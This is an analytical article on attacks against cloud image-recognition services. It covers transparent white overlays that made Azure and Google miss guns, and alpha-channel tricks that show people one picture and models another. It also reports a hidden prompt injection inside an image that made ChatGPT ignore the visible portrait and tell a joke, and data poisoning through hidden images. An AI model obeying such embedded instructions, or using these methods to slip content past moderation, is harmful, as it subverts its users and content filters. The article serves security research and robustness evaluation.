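# Transparent overlays and hidden text as attacks on cloud vision services

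## What do cloud vision services do, and what is unusual about these attacks?

A cloud vision service is a commercial image-recognition model that customers use over the internet. The customer sends a picture, and the service returns labels for its contents, boxes marking where the objects are, or any text in it. Companies use these services to sort photographs, read documents and screen images that users upload to their websites. Renting a model is far cheaper than training one, but customers cannot inspect the model and largely have to trust that it is robust.

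Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image-recognition model err. Most of their methods required programming skill and either a copy of the model or many trials. In 2021 Jaydeep Borkar and Pin-Yu Chen reported that a free image editor was enough. When they laid a partly transparent white layer over pictures, some commercial services missed objects, including guns, that people could still recognise. They also added words that people overlooked but a service could read. Other researchers later used the transparency data in image files so that a person saw one picture and a model received another.

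### One picture, from upload to answer

Google's Cloud Vision API is a good example. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program calls another.) The customer's program sends a request with a picture and a list of the analyses the customer wants. Google Cloud's *Make a Vision API request* lists three ways to supply the picture: as text that encodes the file, as a location in Google's storage, or as a public web address from which Google fetches it.

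The service must first decode the file. Formats such as JPEG and PNG store pictures in compressed form, and decoding turns them back into a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers. Decoding also involves a choice about how to handle transparency, and one of the attacks depends entirely on that choice.

Software usually shrinks the picture next, because many image models take a grid of one fixed size (299 by 299 pixels for Inception, a widely used Google network). For labels, Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* recommends sending 640 by 480 pixels. For optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the text visible in an image into machine-readable characters, it recommends 1024 by 768, and the service works from the original image unless it exceeds 75 million pixels. Very small letters, which heavy shrinking would erase, therefore have a fair chance of reaching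 the OCR model.

The service returns a list of names, each with a confidence score. Google Cloud's sample reply for a photograph of a dog lists "dog" at 0.97, "vertebrate" at 0.86, "clumber spaniel" and "mammal" at 0.85, and "english cocker spaniel" at 0.76. The five scores add up to more than 4, so they cannot be a single probability divided among the names. The same dog also scores well as two different breeds.

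Object detection identifies the objects in a picture and where they are. The service returns the corners of a box around each object, as fractions of the picture's width and height. In the example in Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects*, the service found a bicycle with a score of 0.89, one wheel at 0.90, another wheel at 0.63, and a "tire" at 0.56 with exactly the same box as the first wheel. For text, the service returns the whole string, then each word with its own box, according to Google Cloud's *Detect and extract text from images*.

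The customer's own software determines what happens next. For example, a website might block any upload in which "gun" scores above 0.8. An attacker could then get past the block by lowering the score to 0.7, even if "gun" still appears in the reply. Google also returns only ten results by default, so a label that drops to eleventh place disappears from the reply.

### The products behind the names

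Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell general services, which cover a wide range of everyday things and scenes. Google still uses the name Cloud Vision API. The service that Borkar and Chen knew as Azure's Computer Vision API is now Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools*. Its Image Analysis part offers both tagging and object detection, which Microsoft says adds box coordinates to each tag. The distinction matters when reading test results, because researchers sometimes write "detection" for services that returned only labels. Microsoft will shut the Image Analysis API down on 25 September 2028. The replacements it suggests include its GPT models, which are vision-language models that take images and text together and answer in text.

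Amazon Rekognition has kept its name. Its labelling command, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents in *DetectLabels*, accepts JPEG and PNG files. Rekognition scores run from 0 to 100 and Google's from 0 to 1, so a threshold that works for one provider does not carry over to another. The score that comes with a bounding box expresses confidence in the box's accuracy, according to AWS's *Instance*. AWS closed Rekognition's streaming-video and bulk-image features to new customers on 30 April 2026, but the other features are unchanged, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

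Moderation specialists such as Sightengine and PicPurify, both included in the 2021 test, offer a narrower service. A customer sends an upload and gets back scores for content a website may want to keep out, such as nudity or weapons. The two kinds of service overlap, since Google and Microsoft offer adult-content filters too. But missing a gun in a picture is a more serious failure for a moderation service, which customers buy to detect such content, than for a general service that returns a poor label like "metal".

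A provider can also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list new OCR models in October 2021 and December 2023, a new object-detection model in December 2023 and a new label model in August 2024. Google usually keeps the old model available for about 180 days and then withdraws it. If Google followed that schedule, a success rate from early 2021 describes models that customers can no longer use.

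### The conventional adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Deep neural networks classify ordinary pictures with state-of-the-art accuracy, but crafted changes to the pictures make the networks misclassify them, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan noted in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

In the conventional version, the change has to be small, and researchers measure its overall size with a single number called a norm. If x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the list of changes, the attacker looks for a δ that makes the model mislabel x + δ while keeping the norm of δ at or below a limit ε. A common choice is the maximum norm, which is the size of the largest change to any one value. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, no value may change by more than 8,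 which people hardly notice.

Other bounds limit how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) contrasts its own method, which can change every pixel but only slightly, with an attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues, who made large changes only to the pixels on a pair of glasses frames.

With the model in hand, finding δ is a matter of calculus. The gradient of the model's error shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the error grow. The simplest method moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

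x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the error and y the correct label. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure and internal parameters, and so can compute gradients. Cloud customers have only black-box access, which means they can send pictures and see the answers. Each picture sent is called a query.

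A black-box attacker has to alter the picture, send it, and keep the alteration if the score for the correct label falls. Testing one value at a time is impractical, because a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels holds about 268,000 values and a single estimate of the gradient would take about as many queries. Better methods need far fewer, but Qi Xia and Qian Chen still describe hundreds or even thousands of rounds in *AlphaDog*, a paper from a 2025 security conference. (Qian Chen is not the Chen of the 2021 paper.) Providers also limit queries, and they may notice many near-identical pictures from one account.

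Xia and Chen also define a no-box attacker, who has no access to the model and sends it no queries. The term slightly overstates the attacker's ignorance, because their attack relies on a guess that the system discards a file's transparency data. The guess was correct for 98 of the 100 systems they examined.

The hand-made overlays of 2021 count as black-box attacks at the cheap end. Someone edits a picture, sends it and sees what comes back.

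### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of altered images on which the service gives the wrong result the attacker wanted. The rate is meaningful only if the service handled the unaltered images correctly. If the service missed a gun in the original image, missing it again in the altered one doesn't show that the attack worked.

Success rates often come from small sets of pictures, and a confidence interval shows how much that matters. It gives a range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well, and it has nothing to do with the confidence scores that a service returns. For a rate p measured on n images, a rough 95% interval is

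p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an attack works on 40% of the test images, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 54% with 50 images and 37% to 43% with 1,000. The normal approximation used to calculate these intervals fails when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an attack works on all of 20 images, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, even though 20 images are too few to establish the rate exactly. A rule of thumb for this case, subtracting 3/n from 100% for n images, puts the lower limit at about 85%. Confidence intervals don't measure how closely the test images resemble those that real customers upload.

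### Transparency inside a file

A pixel in an ordinary photograph consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. Formats such as PNG can store a fourth, the alpha channel, which gives the pixel's opacity on a scale from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). To display such a file, software has to lay it on some background colour and compute the visible result, a step known as compositing:

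displayed = alpha × stored + (1 − alpha) × background

The software applies this to red, green and blue separately. How the file looks depends on the program that opens it. A web browser with a white background (255) displays a black pixel (0) with alpha at 0.5 as about 128, a middle grey. Windows 10 Photos uses a dark grey background, which Xia and Chen give as 64, so it displays the same pixel as 32, close to black. Software that drops the alpha channel gets plain black.

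### The argument of 2021

In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, presented at a workshop on security and safety in machine learning, Borkar and Chen argued that robustness tests of vision services had concentrated on conventional small-noise attacks and left out changes that need no programming, no computing power and few queries. If such changes work, nearly anyone with a motive could attack these services, not just a few specialists. The reported success rates for the overlays were 52% on Azure and 36% on Google.

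An overlay is made using the compositing formula, with the original picture as the background and white as the top layer. At 50% opacity, it changes a black pixel by about 128 steps, sixteen times the limit in the example with ε = 8, and halves the contrast between any two pixels underneath. Even if a service passed every test within that limit, the results would not show how it handles the overlay.

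The claim to novelty is somewhat too broad, because attacks using large, visible changes existed before 2021. The glasses frames are one example. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) randomly shifted the hue and saturation of whole pictures while leaving the brightness component unchanged, and a classifier misidentified the recoloured dogs and frogs. Borkar and Chen could still fairly say that unskilled attackers had been neglected.

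That attacker also gives up the invisibility that conventional noise aims for, since anyone can see a white haze over a photograph. This hardly matters to someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter, because the eventual viewers only need to recognise the content. It is a serious drawback where a human moderator also looks at the uploads.

### Three meanings of "transparent" and "hidden"

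The literature uses these two words for attacks that work in quite different ways.

In an overlay attack, the attacker lays partly transparent white over parts of a picture so that the service misses or mislabels an object that people still recognise. Saving the edited picture blends the white into it, so the model makes this mistake on the same pixels that people see.

An alpha-channel attack can work even if the recognition model makes no mistakes. The attacker stores one picture in the file's red, green and blue values and sets the alpha channel so that compositing produces a different one. People see the composited picture, but a system that ignores alpha passes only the stored colours to its model, which may then correctly label a picture that people don't see.

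Hidden text is lettering so small or so close in colour to its surroundings that people overlook it but software can read it. It can be fully opaque. As with an overlay, the person and the service receive the same pixels, but the service picks up more than the person does, whereas it picks up less when an image has an overlay.

A service can flatten an upload by compositing it once on a plain background and discarding the alpha channel. This stops an alpha-channel attack, provided that the model and any human viewer both get the flattened copy. Flattening leaves overlays and faint lettering intact because they are part of the visible picture.

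## How often did transparent overlays make a service miss a gun?

Borkar and Chen report that white patches made Microsoft's Azure service miss or mislabel a gun in 26 of 50 pictures and Google's in 18 of 50. Two services that specialise in spotting weapons did far better. Sightengine failed on four or five pictures and PicPurify on one or two. The counts are small, and the experiment left out some basic checks. The percentages Borkar and Chen give for the strength of the white are probably not opacities, which matters a good deal for explaining why the attack worked.

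### The procedure

The photographs came from a weapons dataset on Kaggle, a website where people share data. Borkar and Chen altered them with a free web tool that makes parts of a picture transparent, then uploaded the results to the four companies' online demos.

They placed the white in two ways. Sometimes they let the tool choose the area, starting at a setting of 10% and raising it by 5 to 10 points at a time. Otherwise they picked an area at random and entered its colour values in the tool, starting at 5% and going up by 1 or 2 points. They sent each new version to the service and raised the setting if the service still found the gun. If the service missed the gun on the first attempt, they lowered the setting to find the weakest version that still worked. A person had to be able to tell what each picture showed.

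In their worked example of the downward search, Google's service failed on a gun picture at 5% and 4% but not at 3%, so they kept the 4% version. Other pictures needed much higher settings. Google's service labelled one gun a hat at 55%, and Sightengine missed another at 28%.

Because of this search, the success rates are the share of pictures for which at least one setting worked. Borkar and Chen found such a setting for 52% of the pictures they tested on Azure. Someone who added a white patch to a single picture and uploaded it without testing it first should expect a lower success rate.

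### The results and their margins

| Service | Success rate | 95% interval | Average setting, tool picks the area | Average setting, authors pick the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 52% | 39–65% | 39.37% (4 queries) | 6.87% (3 queries) |
| Google | 36% | 24–50% | 47.08% (5 queries) | 6.71% (4 queries) |
| Sightengine | 9% | 3–21% | 43.25% (4 queries) | 6% (2 queries) |
| PicPurify | 2% | 0.4–10% | 30% (3 queries) | no success |

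Borkar and Chen give no intervals. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which includes every underlying rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, with the standard error calculated from that underlying rate. For Azure and Google, the intervals are nearly the same as those from the rough formula, but Wilson's method still works with only one success in 50.

The 16-point difference between Azure and Google has a 95% interval from about −3 to 35, so the test doesn't establish that Azure was weaker than Google. It doesn't establish a difference between Sightengine and PicPurify either.

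Two of the entries conflict with other details in the paper. One is 9%, but 9% of 50 pictures is 4.5. Four successes would be 8% and five would be 10%. Four successes out of 43 to 47 pictures would round to 9%, so perhaps a few pictures were dropped, but Borkar and Chen list 50 for every service. The other is PicPurify's 2%, which is one picture, yet a caption names two altered pictures that got past it. Two would make 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 13%. Neither discrepancy changes the finding that the general services did poorly, but with counts this low, a single picture can double a rate.

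The query counts are low, but they cover only the pictures on which the attack worked. Borkar and Chen don't report how many attempts they made on the rest, which for PicPurify were nearly all the pictures.

The query counts also suggest that the search went up in steps of about ten percentage points. Starting at 10%, such a search reaches 30% on the third query and 50% on the fifth, close to the table's figures for PicPurify and Google. Under the published rule, the search goes downward only if the first attempt succeeds, so the weakest setting that would have worked may be several points below the reported one.

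Borkar and Chen don't say how they divided the 50 pictures between the two ways of placing the white. The table gives one pooled success rate per service, so it can't show which way worked more often.

### What a white layer does to contrast

Borkar and Chen offer no account of why white patches should hide a gun from a model. Lost contrast is the obvious candidate. With white as the top layer at opacity a, the compositing formula turns a pixel value x into

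x′ = (1 − a)x + 255a

Take two pixels and subtract. The white term cancels, which leaves

x′₁ − x′₂ = (1 − a)(x₁ − x₂)

The layer multiplies every difference between pixel values in the covered area by (1 − a). If a gun pixel has the value 40 and the background beside it 200, a layer at 47% opacity raises them to about 141 and 226, and the difference falls from 160 to about 85. A model uses such differences to find shapes, so it gets roughly half as much signal from the gun's outline.

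However, contrast loss alone should be fairly easy to handle. A uniform layer over the whole picture multiplies every pixel value by one constant and adds another. If software subtracts the picture's average and divides by its standard deviation, both constants disappear and the original comes back, apart from rounding. A uniform layer would hardly affect a service that did this to every upload.

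A patch over part of the picture is harder to correct for, because no single correction fits both the covered and the uncovered area. The patch's border also adds an edge that is stronger than the gun's own outline. Where the border crosses the gun, pixel values jump from 40 to 141, a step of 101, while the gun's outline inside the patch is a step of only 85. People can tell that a pale film is lying over an object, but a model trained on ordinary photographs may have seen few examples of one.

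### Evidence from fog

Researchers have tested detectors in fog far more often than under transparent white patches, but the arithmetic for adding either to an image is much the same. The usual formula for synthetic fog mixes each pixel with one fixed pale or grey value, and the share of that value grows with distance from the camera.

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added fog at ten strengths to footage of drones and tested YOLOv5m, a detector trained on clear footage. Between clear air and the thickest fog, the detector's mean average precision, a measure of how many objects it finds, how few false alarms it raises and how tightly its boxes fit, fell by 96%. Most of the drop occurred in light to moderate fog. In one frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest strengths,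 with falling confidence, and missed it at all the others.

When software applies a confidence threshold, a gradual loss of confidence like this causes a sudden miss once the score falls below the threshold. That would explain how a small change in a setting can turn a service's correct result into a wrong one.

The effect was milder on street scenes. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) ran a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on city photographs with three strengths of realistic fog. It kept 83%, 69% and 51% of its clear-weather score as the fog thickened. When they also trained it on copies of the training pictures repainted in the style of random artworks, it kept 72% in the thickest fog. Much of the loss therefore came from what the detector had learned, since the foggy pictures still contained the information it needed.

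In contrast, *COD10K-C* (2026) found that models for detecting camouflaged objects kept about 97% of their clean-image score in fog, and that changes in brightness and contrast also reduced their scores only a little, even though such models might be expected to depend on small differences in contrast. The paper's explanation is that these changes leave the spatial structure of the image intact, and that batch normalisation, a standard component of these networks, compensates for part of the shift. Three of the models lost about a quarter of their score under motion blur, which does disturb the spatial structure.

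Michaelis and colleagues had similarly found that, across 15 kinds of image damage, detectors did slightly better on those that changed the pixel values more. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole picture but preserve local detail, while badly corrupting a few pixels can make detection much worse.

Fog ruined the drone detector but barely affected the camouflage models, perhaps partly because "fog" can mean very different amounts of change to an image. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found that the same severity number in the standard corruptions can stand for very different amounts of damage. From its measurements, the strongest standard fog works out to a typical change of about 66 steps per pixel value, and the strongest contrast reduction to about 58. White at 47% opacity changes a mid-grey pixel by 60.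 If Google's 47% was an opacity, the covered areas changed about as much as pictures do in the harshest standard tests.

An overlay's effect also depends on what is in the picture. A drone against the sky may be a few dozen pixels across, with little texture to help a service identify it. *WiSE-OD* (2025) suggests that reducing contrast does more harm in infrared pictures than in others because they have so little contrast to begin with. A black pistol on a dark jacket would also have little contrast to lose. If the two differ by 20 brightness steps, an overlay at 47% opacity reduces the difference to about 11.

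So lost contrast can make a detector miss an object that people still see, but not reliably. None of these studies tested the commercial models of 2021 or a white patch on a gun.

### What the percentage probably measured

All of this assumes that the percentages in the table are opacities. Borkar and Chen's terms for them, "transparency percentage" and "transparency intensity", suggest that they are, but the procedure casts doubt on it. To place a patch in a chosen area, they gave the tool the area's colour. An opacity control doesn't need a colour, and a colour alone can't specify where to put a patch unless the tool works on every pixel of that colour.

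Browserling's *JPG Transparency Maker*, the tool Borkar and Chen link to, did work that way in 2025. The user names a colour and the software makes pixels of that colour transparent. The percentage sets how many similar shades also disappear, from none at 0% to many at 10% or 20%. The other options control the picture's outer edges and smoothing, and none sets an opacity. A related Browserling tool, *create transparent image*, has a similar "transparency threshold" with a default of 10%, which is also where Borkar and Chen started when they let the tool pick the area.

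The averages are also consistent with the percentage being a tolerance. Borkar and Chen needed only about 6% or 7% when they entered a colour from the picture, compared with 30% to 47% when they let the tool choose. A colour taken from the right place would need little tolerance to reach the pixels that matter.

If the percentage means opacity, the 4% example is very odd. White at 4% opacity would raise a gun pixel's value from 40 to about 49 out of 255, a change hardly anyone would see. Google's service would have had to miss the gun because of this overlay, yet detect it when the opacity was 3%. If the percentage means colour-matching tolerance, each extra point adds more pixels to the patch, so a change in the result is much less surprising.

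Browserling may have changed the tool between 2021 and 2025, so the matter isn't settled. Colour tolerance is nevertheless much the likelier reading.

If it is right, the alteration looked quite different from a veil. Browserling gives no formula for similarity, but if the percentage is a share of the distance from black to white, a tolerance of 6.7% around a gun pixel of 40 would take in greys from about 23 to 57. On a white page, all of those pixels would show as 255. Against a background of 200, large parts of the gun would change from 160 steps darker to 55 steps lighter, with the remaining dark details scattered among them. The contrast formula would apply only along the smoothed edges, where the tool leaves some pixels partly transparent.

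This kind of damage is more like covering parts of an object than dimming all of it. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) compared image classifiers with 20 people on photographs of partly covered objects. With two outliers excluded, the people correctly named 95% of the uncovered objects, 86% of those up to half hidden and 80% of those more than half hidden. The best model scored 94%, 84% and 77%. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, scored 76%, 70% and 59%.

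Solid covering reduced accuracy about equally for people and models, which doesn't help an attacker, who needs a picture that people can read and the model can't. When scattered covering left the object visible only through holes, as fences and leaves do, the models' accuracy fell much further than people's, and convolutional networks' accuracy fell furthest. A tool that removes pixels by colour could well produce holes like these all over a gun. Kassaw and colleagues tested classification, not detection, so this is only a plausible mechanism for the 2021 result.

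The format of the uploaded file, which Borkar and Chen don't give, may also matter. If the file kept an alpha channel that a service ignored, the model may not have received the white at all.

The success rates hold whichever interpretation is correct, because they depend only on what the services returned. But readers can't use the average settings to measure how much the pictures changed, since 5% might replace a few pixels in one photograph and most of the gun in another.

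### What counted as a success

Borkar and Chen counted an attack as successful if the service missed the gun or mislabeled it, but they don't say how often each happened. Both errors have the same effect on a website that blocks weapons, as long as "gun" appears nowhere in the reply. But general services return lists of labels. Google's wrong labels included "packaged goods", "camera" and "grooming trimmer", and Borkar and Chen don't say whether a correct label appeared further down the list. They add that unsuccessful attacks still "significantly degrade the accuracy", but don't give the scores.

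The published procedure has no step for sending the unaltered picture to the service. Borkar and Chen confirm that the service found the gun in some of the originals they illustrate, but they don't say how many of the 50 it found in all. If Azure had already missed ten of the originals, those ten would have counted as successes at the lowest setting, and the success rate due to the white overlay would be 16 out of 40, or 40%.

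There is also little evidence that the altered pictures met the condition that people must still recognise the gun. Borkar and Chen report no panel of viewers. They presumably judged the pictures themselves, and they knew that every one contained a weapon. It is much easier to see a gun in a damaged photograph after seeing the original. A viewer who had not seen the originals might have found the gun unrecognisable in some of the 26 Azure successes, which would then no longer count as successes.

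Borkar and Chen also did not compare the overlays with opaque patches. Covering the same areas with solid white or grey could have shown whether transparency contributes anything. If a plain sticker of the same size fools Azure just as often, the finding is about covering part of a gun, which is a much older problem. Lowering the contrast across the whole picture would have tested whether reduced contrast explains the misses. The experiment shows that some services failed on these altered pictures, but not which part of the alteration was responsible.

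Borkar and Chen acknowledge that a patch is hard to place on a gun that is very small compared with the picture, and that even a well-placed patch may leave such a gun ambiguous to people. The attack therefore needs a gun large enough for people to recognize despite the patch. They don't say whether they left out photographs with small guns, so the rates may apply mainly to pictures in which the weapon is prominent. They tested only weapons and list other objects as a question for future work.

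### General and specialised services

The clearest result in the table is the gap between the two kinds of service. Azure and Google together failed on 44 of 100 trials, while Sightengine and PicPurify together failed on about six. The gap is large even between the closest pair, Google and Sightengine. If Sightengine failed five trials, its failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than Google's, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 42 points.

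Borkar and Chen explain that Sightengine and PicPurify look more robust because their makers designed them to detect weapons, whereas Azure and Google have to recognise many kinds of things. That is reasonable, since a company that sells weapon detection has good reason to train on guns that are half hidden, badly lit or blurred, and a model trained that way may also handle a patch of white.

The scoring may account for some of the gap, though. A weapon detector only classifies an image as containing a weapon or not, so it misses a gun only if it reports no weapon. A general service chooses among thousands of labels and can miss the gun by ranking any other label higher, such as "camera", which is an understandable guess for a small dark metal object with a hole in it. The specialised services may also have used a lower threshold. Moderation companies often accept some false alarms to avoid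 missing a weapon, and with a low threshold, the confidence score for a gun can fall a long way before the service stops reporting it.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Borkar and Chen report no results for altered pictures without guns. A service that reported a weapon in every hazy photograph would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless to its customers. The sample is also small, with only two services of each kind, and all four models date from 2021 or earlier. The results still favour a specialised service over a general one for catching weapons, but a customer should check how often it raises false alarms on ordinary uploads before relying on it.

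## How can one file show a person and a service different pictures?

In an alpha-channel attack, a person sees the image blended with the viewing program's background, while a model that ignores alpha gets only the stored colours. How much the two pictures can differ, and whether people notice anything, depends on that background.

### Two pixels on different backgrounds

Let brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and take a grey pixel with a stored value of 0.10 and an alpha of 0.444. On a white page, compositing gives

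0.444 × 0.10 + 0.556 × 1 = 0.60

which is a fairly light grey. Software that ignores alpha passes on the stored 0.10, which is nearly black.

If a second pixel beside it has a stored value of 0.50 and an alpha of 0.80, it also comes out at 0.60 on white. A person sees a flat grey patch, but the model receives a strong edge between 0.10 and 0.50, and a hidden picture consists of many such edges.

The two pixels match only on white. The table uses the background greys that Xia and Chen list for two common viewing programs.

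| How software treats the file | First pixel | Second pixel | Step between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores alpha, as many models' loading code does | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| White background, as in most browsers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mac Preview, mid grey (150 of 255) | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Windows 10 Photos, dark grey (64 of 255) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Black background | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

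The edge reappears in Windows 10 Photos at about two-thirds of its stored strength, so someone who opens the file there may well notice a second picture.

### What the arithmetic rules out

For a white background, the compositing formula rearranges to

displayed = stored + (1 − alpha) × (1 − stored)

The added term can't be negative, so a displayed pixel is never darker than the stored one. An attacker can therefore hide a dark picture behind a light one, but not the reverse. Where the visible picture would have to be darker than the hidden one, alpha is capped at 1 and the stored pixel shows unchanged. Xia and Chen illustrate this with a picture of a dog hidden behind one of a cat, displayed in the Chrome browser. When the brightness ranges of the two pictures overlapped by 20%, the dog was easy to see. At 5% its silhouette remained, and with no overlap it disappeared.

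On black, the background term is zero and displayed = alpha × stored, so the limit is reversed and the visible pixel can't be brighter than the stored one. No file can look the same on white and on black while hiding anything, because subtracting the black composite from the white one leaves 1 − alpha, which is zero only for an opaque pixel, and an opaque pixel displays its stored colour. Xia and Chen also found no solution when a program shows the thumbnail on one of these backgrounds and the full picture on the other. They give iPhone Photos as the practical case, although in their own list of viewers it uses white for both.

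Colour restricts the attacker further. Alpha is a single number that applies to red, green and blue alike, so on white it can only make a colour paler. Stored red can fade to pink, but no value of alpha turns it grey or green. Xia and Chen therefore call coloured areas immune, which is true except where pixels are fully transparent. Those pixels display the background whatever their stored colour, so a coloured picture can still lie behind a blank white area. To show people a second detailed picture with its own shading, the attacker has to work in greyscale.

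Viewers with a grey background remain a problem for the attacker. Xia and Chen dealt with them by keeping the hidden picture very dark, with no value above 0.2. Two pixels stored at 0 and 0.20 that both display as 0.60 on white display as about 0.15 and 0.23 in Windows 10 Photos, so the edge between them is much fainter than the one in the table. The visible picture also becomes much darker in that viewer, and the model receives a dim image that uses at most 52 of the usual 256 shades.

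Xia and Chen report a mean squared error below 0.08 between the intended picture and the displayed one as evidence that people would notice nothing on grey. This limit is loose because, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.28, more than a quarter of the range.

### AlphaDog's test of 100 systems

Xia and Chen presented their attack, AlphaDog, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. They made 6,500 attack images, of which 2,000 were PNG files, 4,000 were in other formats and 500 targeted Google's Bard and Gemini. They examined 80 open-source models and 20 cloud systems.

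With the open-source models, the researchers could read the code that loads the pictures. OpenCV, a widely used image library, returns only the three colour channels by default. TensorFlow I/O and Pillow can also read the transparency channel, but programmers typically kept only the three colour channels. The neural network plays no part in this, so models of very different design shared the weakness.

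Outsiders cannot read a cloud service's code, but Xia and Chen describe a simple way to test how it handles transparency. The tester uploads a completely transparent picture whose stored colour is red. If the service returns "red", it has dropped the alpha channel. If it returns "white" or "black", it has composited the picture on a background of that colour.

Of the 100 systems, 98 discarded alpha. In their slides, Xia and Chen name the two exceptions as the Google Cloud Vision API and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Their paper lists Cloud Vision as using a white background and Bard as using a black one. Amazon Rekognition, one of the 98, identified Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence in an image that people saw as a grey photograph of Joe Biden. Other examples involved a road sign and an X-ray.

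Microsoft's Azure was also among the 98. If it already dropped alpha in 2021, a transparent patch in a file that kept its alpha channel could have affected it only if Borkar and Chen's editing tool also overwrote the stored colours. Azure did worst of the four services, so the stored colours probably did change somehow.

### Why the success rate is 100%

Xia and Chen claim a 100% attack success rate with 100% confidence. This rate isn't comparable to the 52% that Borkar and Chen reported for overlays on Azure, because the two studies define success differently. An overlay succeeds when it makes a model misread an image. AlphaDog gives the model an ordinary, if dark, picture of whatever the attacker wants it to name, so the attack counts as successful when a system drops alpha and correctly recognises, for example, a husky. The number of systems that drop alpha is therefore more informative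 than the success rate.

Even so, a perfect score would be surprising, since image models make mistakes on ordinary photographs and these were dim. Xia and Chen say they ran two sets of 1,000 images through the 98 systems, but they give no scores for individual models. They tested file formats on the cloud systems with a single cat-and-dog example, saved in five formats. PNG was the only format that all the cloud systems accepted, and the PNG version worked on every one. They also say that ChatGPT-4 allowed 25 queries every three hours at the time. At that rate, one set of 1,000 images would have taken five days.

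The paper's format test counts Google Cloud Vision among the successes, which conflicts with the paper's own analysis. An alpha-channel attack needs the service and the viewer to use different backgrounds. Xia and Chen list the combinations that occur with real viewing programs, and none involves a service that composites on white, as Cloud Vision does. Someone who opens the file in a browser sees the same picture that Cloud Vision analyses.

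The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini. Its main list includes the Gemini Pro Vision API among the systems that drop the alpha channel, but its evaluation lists Bard and Gemini as the two that behave differently. Google renamed Bard to Gemini, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

The evidence about people is thinner than the evidence about software. Xia and Chen recruited 20 participants aged 18 to 45 around a university campus. All of them named the picture they were meant to see, and none noticed anything wrong. With only 20 people, that result could still occur if about 15% of such viewers would notice something. Xia and Chen don't say how many images each person looked at or on what background, and the table of pixels shows how much what a viewer sees depends on the background.

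### The demonstrations of 2024

A year before that conference, McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, reported the same effect on 16 systems, including ChatGPT's vision model, the image generator Midjourney and the object detector YOLOv5. In one example, people saw an aircraft at an airport gate, but ChatGPT described a mushroom cloud. As a control, they submitted the aircraft picture without an alpha layer. ChatGPT then described the aircraft, which shows that it could recognise the visible picture when it received it.

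Their examples also show that a model can receive the hidden picture and still fail to recognize it. Given a mushroom cloud hidden behind a baseball field, YOLOv5 ranked "volcano" first with a score of 0.06, just ahead of "dromedary" at 0.05. Several captioning programs given a hidden Ferrari logo, a prancing horse on a shield, returned "a painting of a cow with a cross on it". The alpha trick worked completely in these cases, since nothing of the visible picture came through, but an attacker who needed the word "Ferrari" would still have failed.

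McKee and Noever concede that the method had a low success rate in practice unless someone tuned each pair of pictures by hand and the viewer used a light background. Otherwise the hidden layer showed. Xia and Chen's brightness limits explain the difficulty, since a pair that violates them can't work on a white background at any transparency setting.

Hidden images can also corrupt training data. McKee and Noever trained a small classifier, MobileNetV2, on two classes of aircraft pictures that looked identical to people, but one class had a mushroom cloud in its stored colours. The classifier learned to separate them perfectly. A person checking such a collection by eye would find nothing wrong, and the damage would stay in the trained model after the files were gone.

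Noever and McKee's second paper, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), appeared the following month and extended the attack to hidden text as well as pictures. People saw a portrait of Thomas Edison, while the stored colours contained an instruction to ignore it and tell a joke about Tesla cars. ChatGPT told the joke. The paper also reports that Bard had resisted the earlier attack but that the February 2024 version of Google's Gemini did not. Bard's resistance fits with Xia and Chen's finding that it composited its input. The later success is harder to interpret because Noever and McKee had tuned their images in the meantime. Google may have changed how it loaded files, or Noever and McKee may have adapted the attack to a black background.

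### Video

Most video players show transparent areas on black, so the visible picture has to be the darker of the two. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to video by keeping the visible film below 40% of full brightness and the hidden one above 40%. Both films had to be greyscale, and the file had to be in a format that supports transparency, which ordinary MP4 files don't.

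Yi and colleagues made ten such videos by pairing 20 street scenes filmed from a car, and ran five object detectors on them. They compared the detectors' boxes with the known positions of objects in 21 candidate videos, including the two source videos. The hidden video was the best match for every detector and every pair. The average overlap score was 44% with the hidden video and 8% with the visible one.

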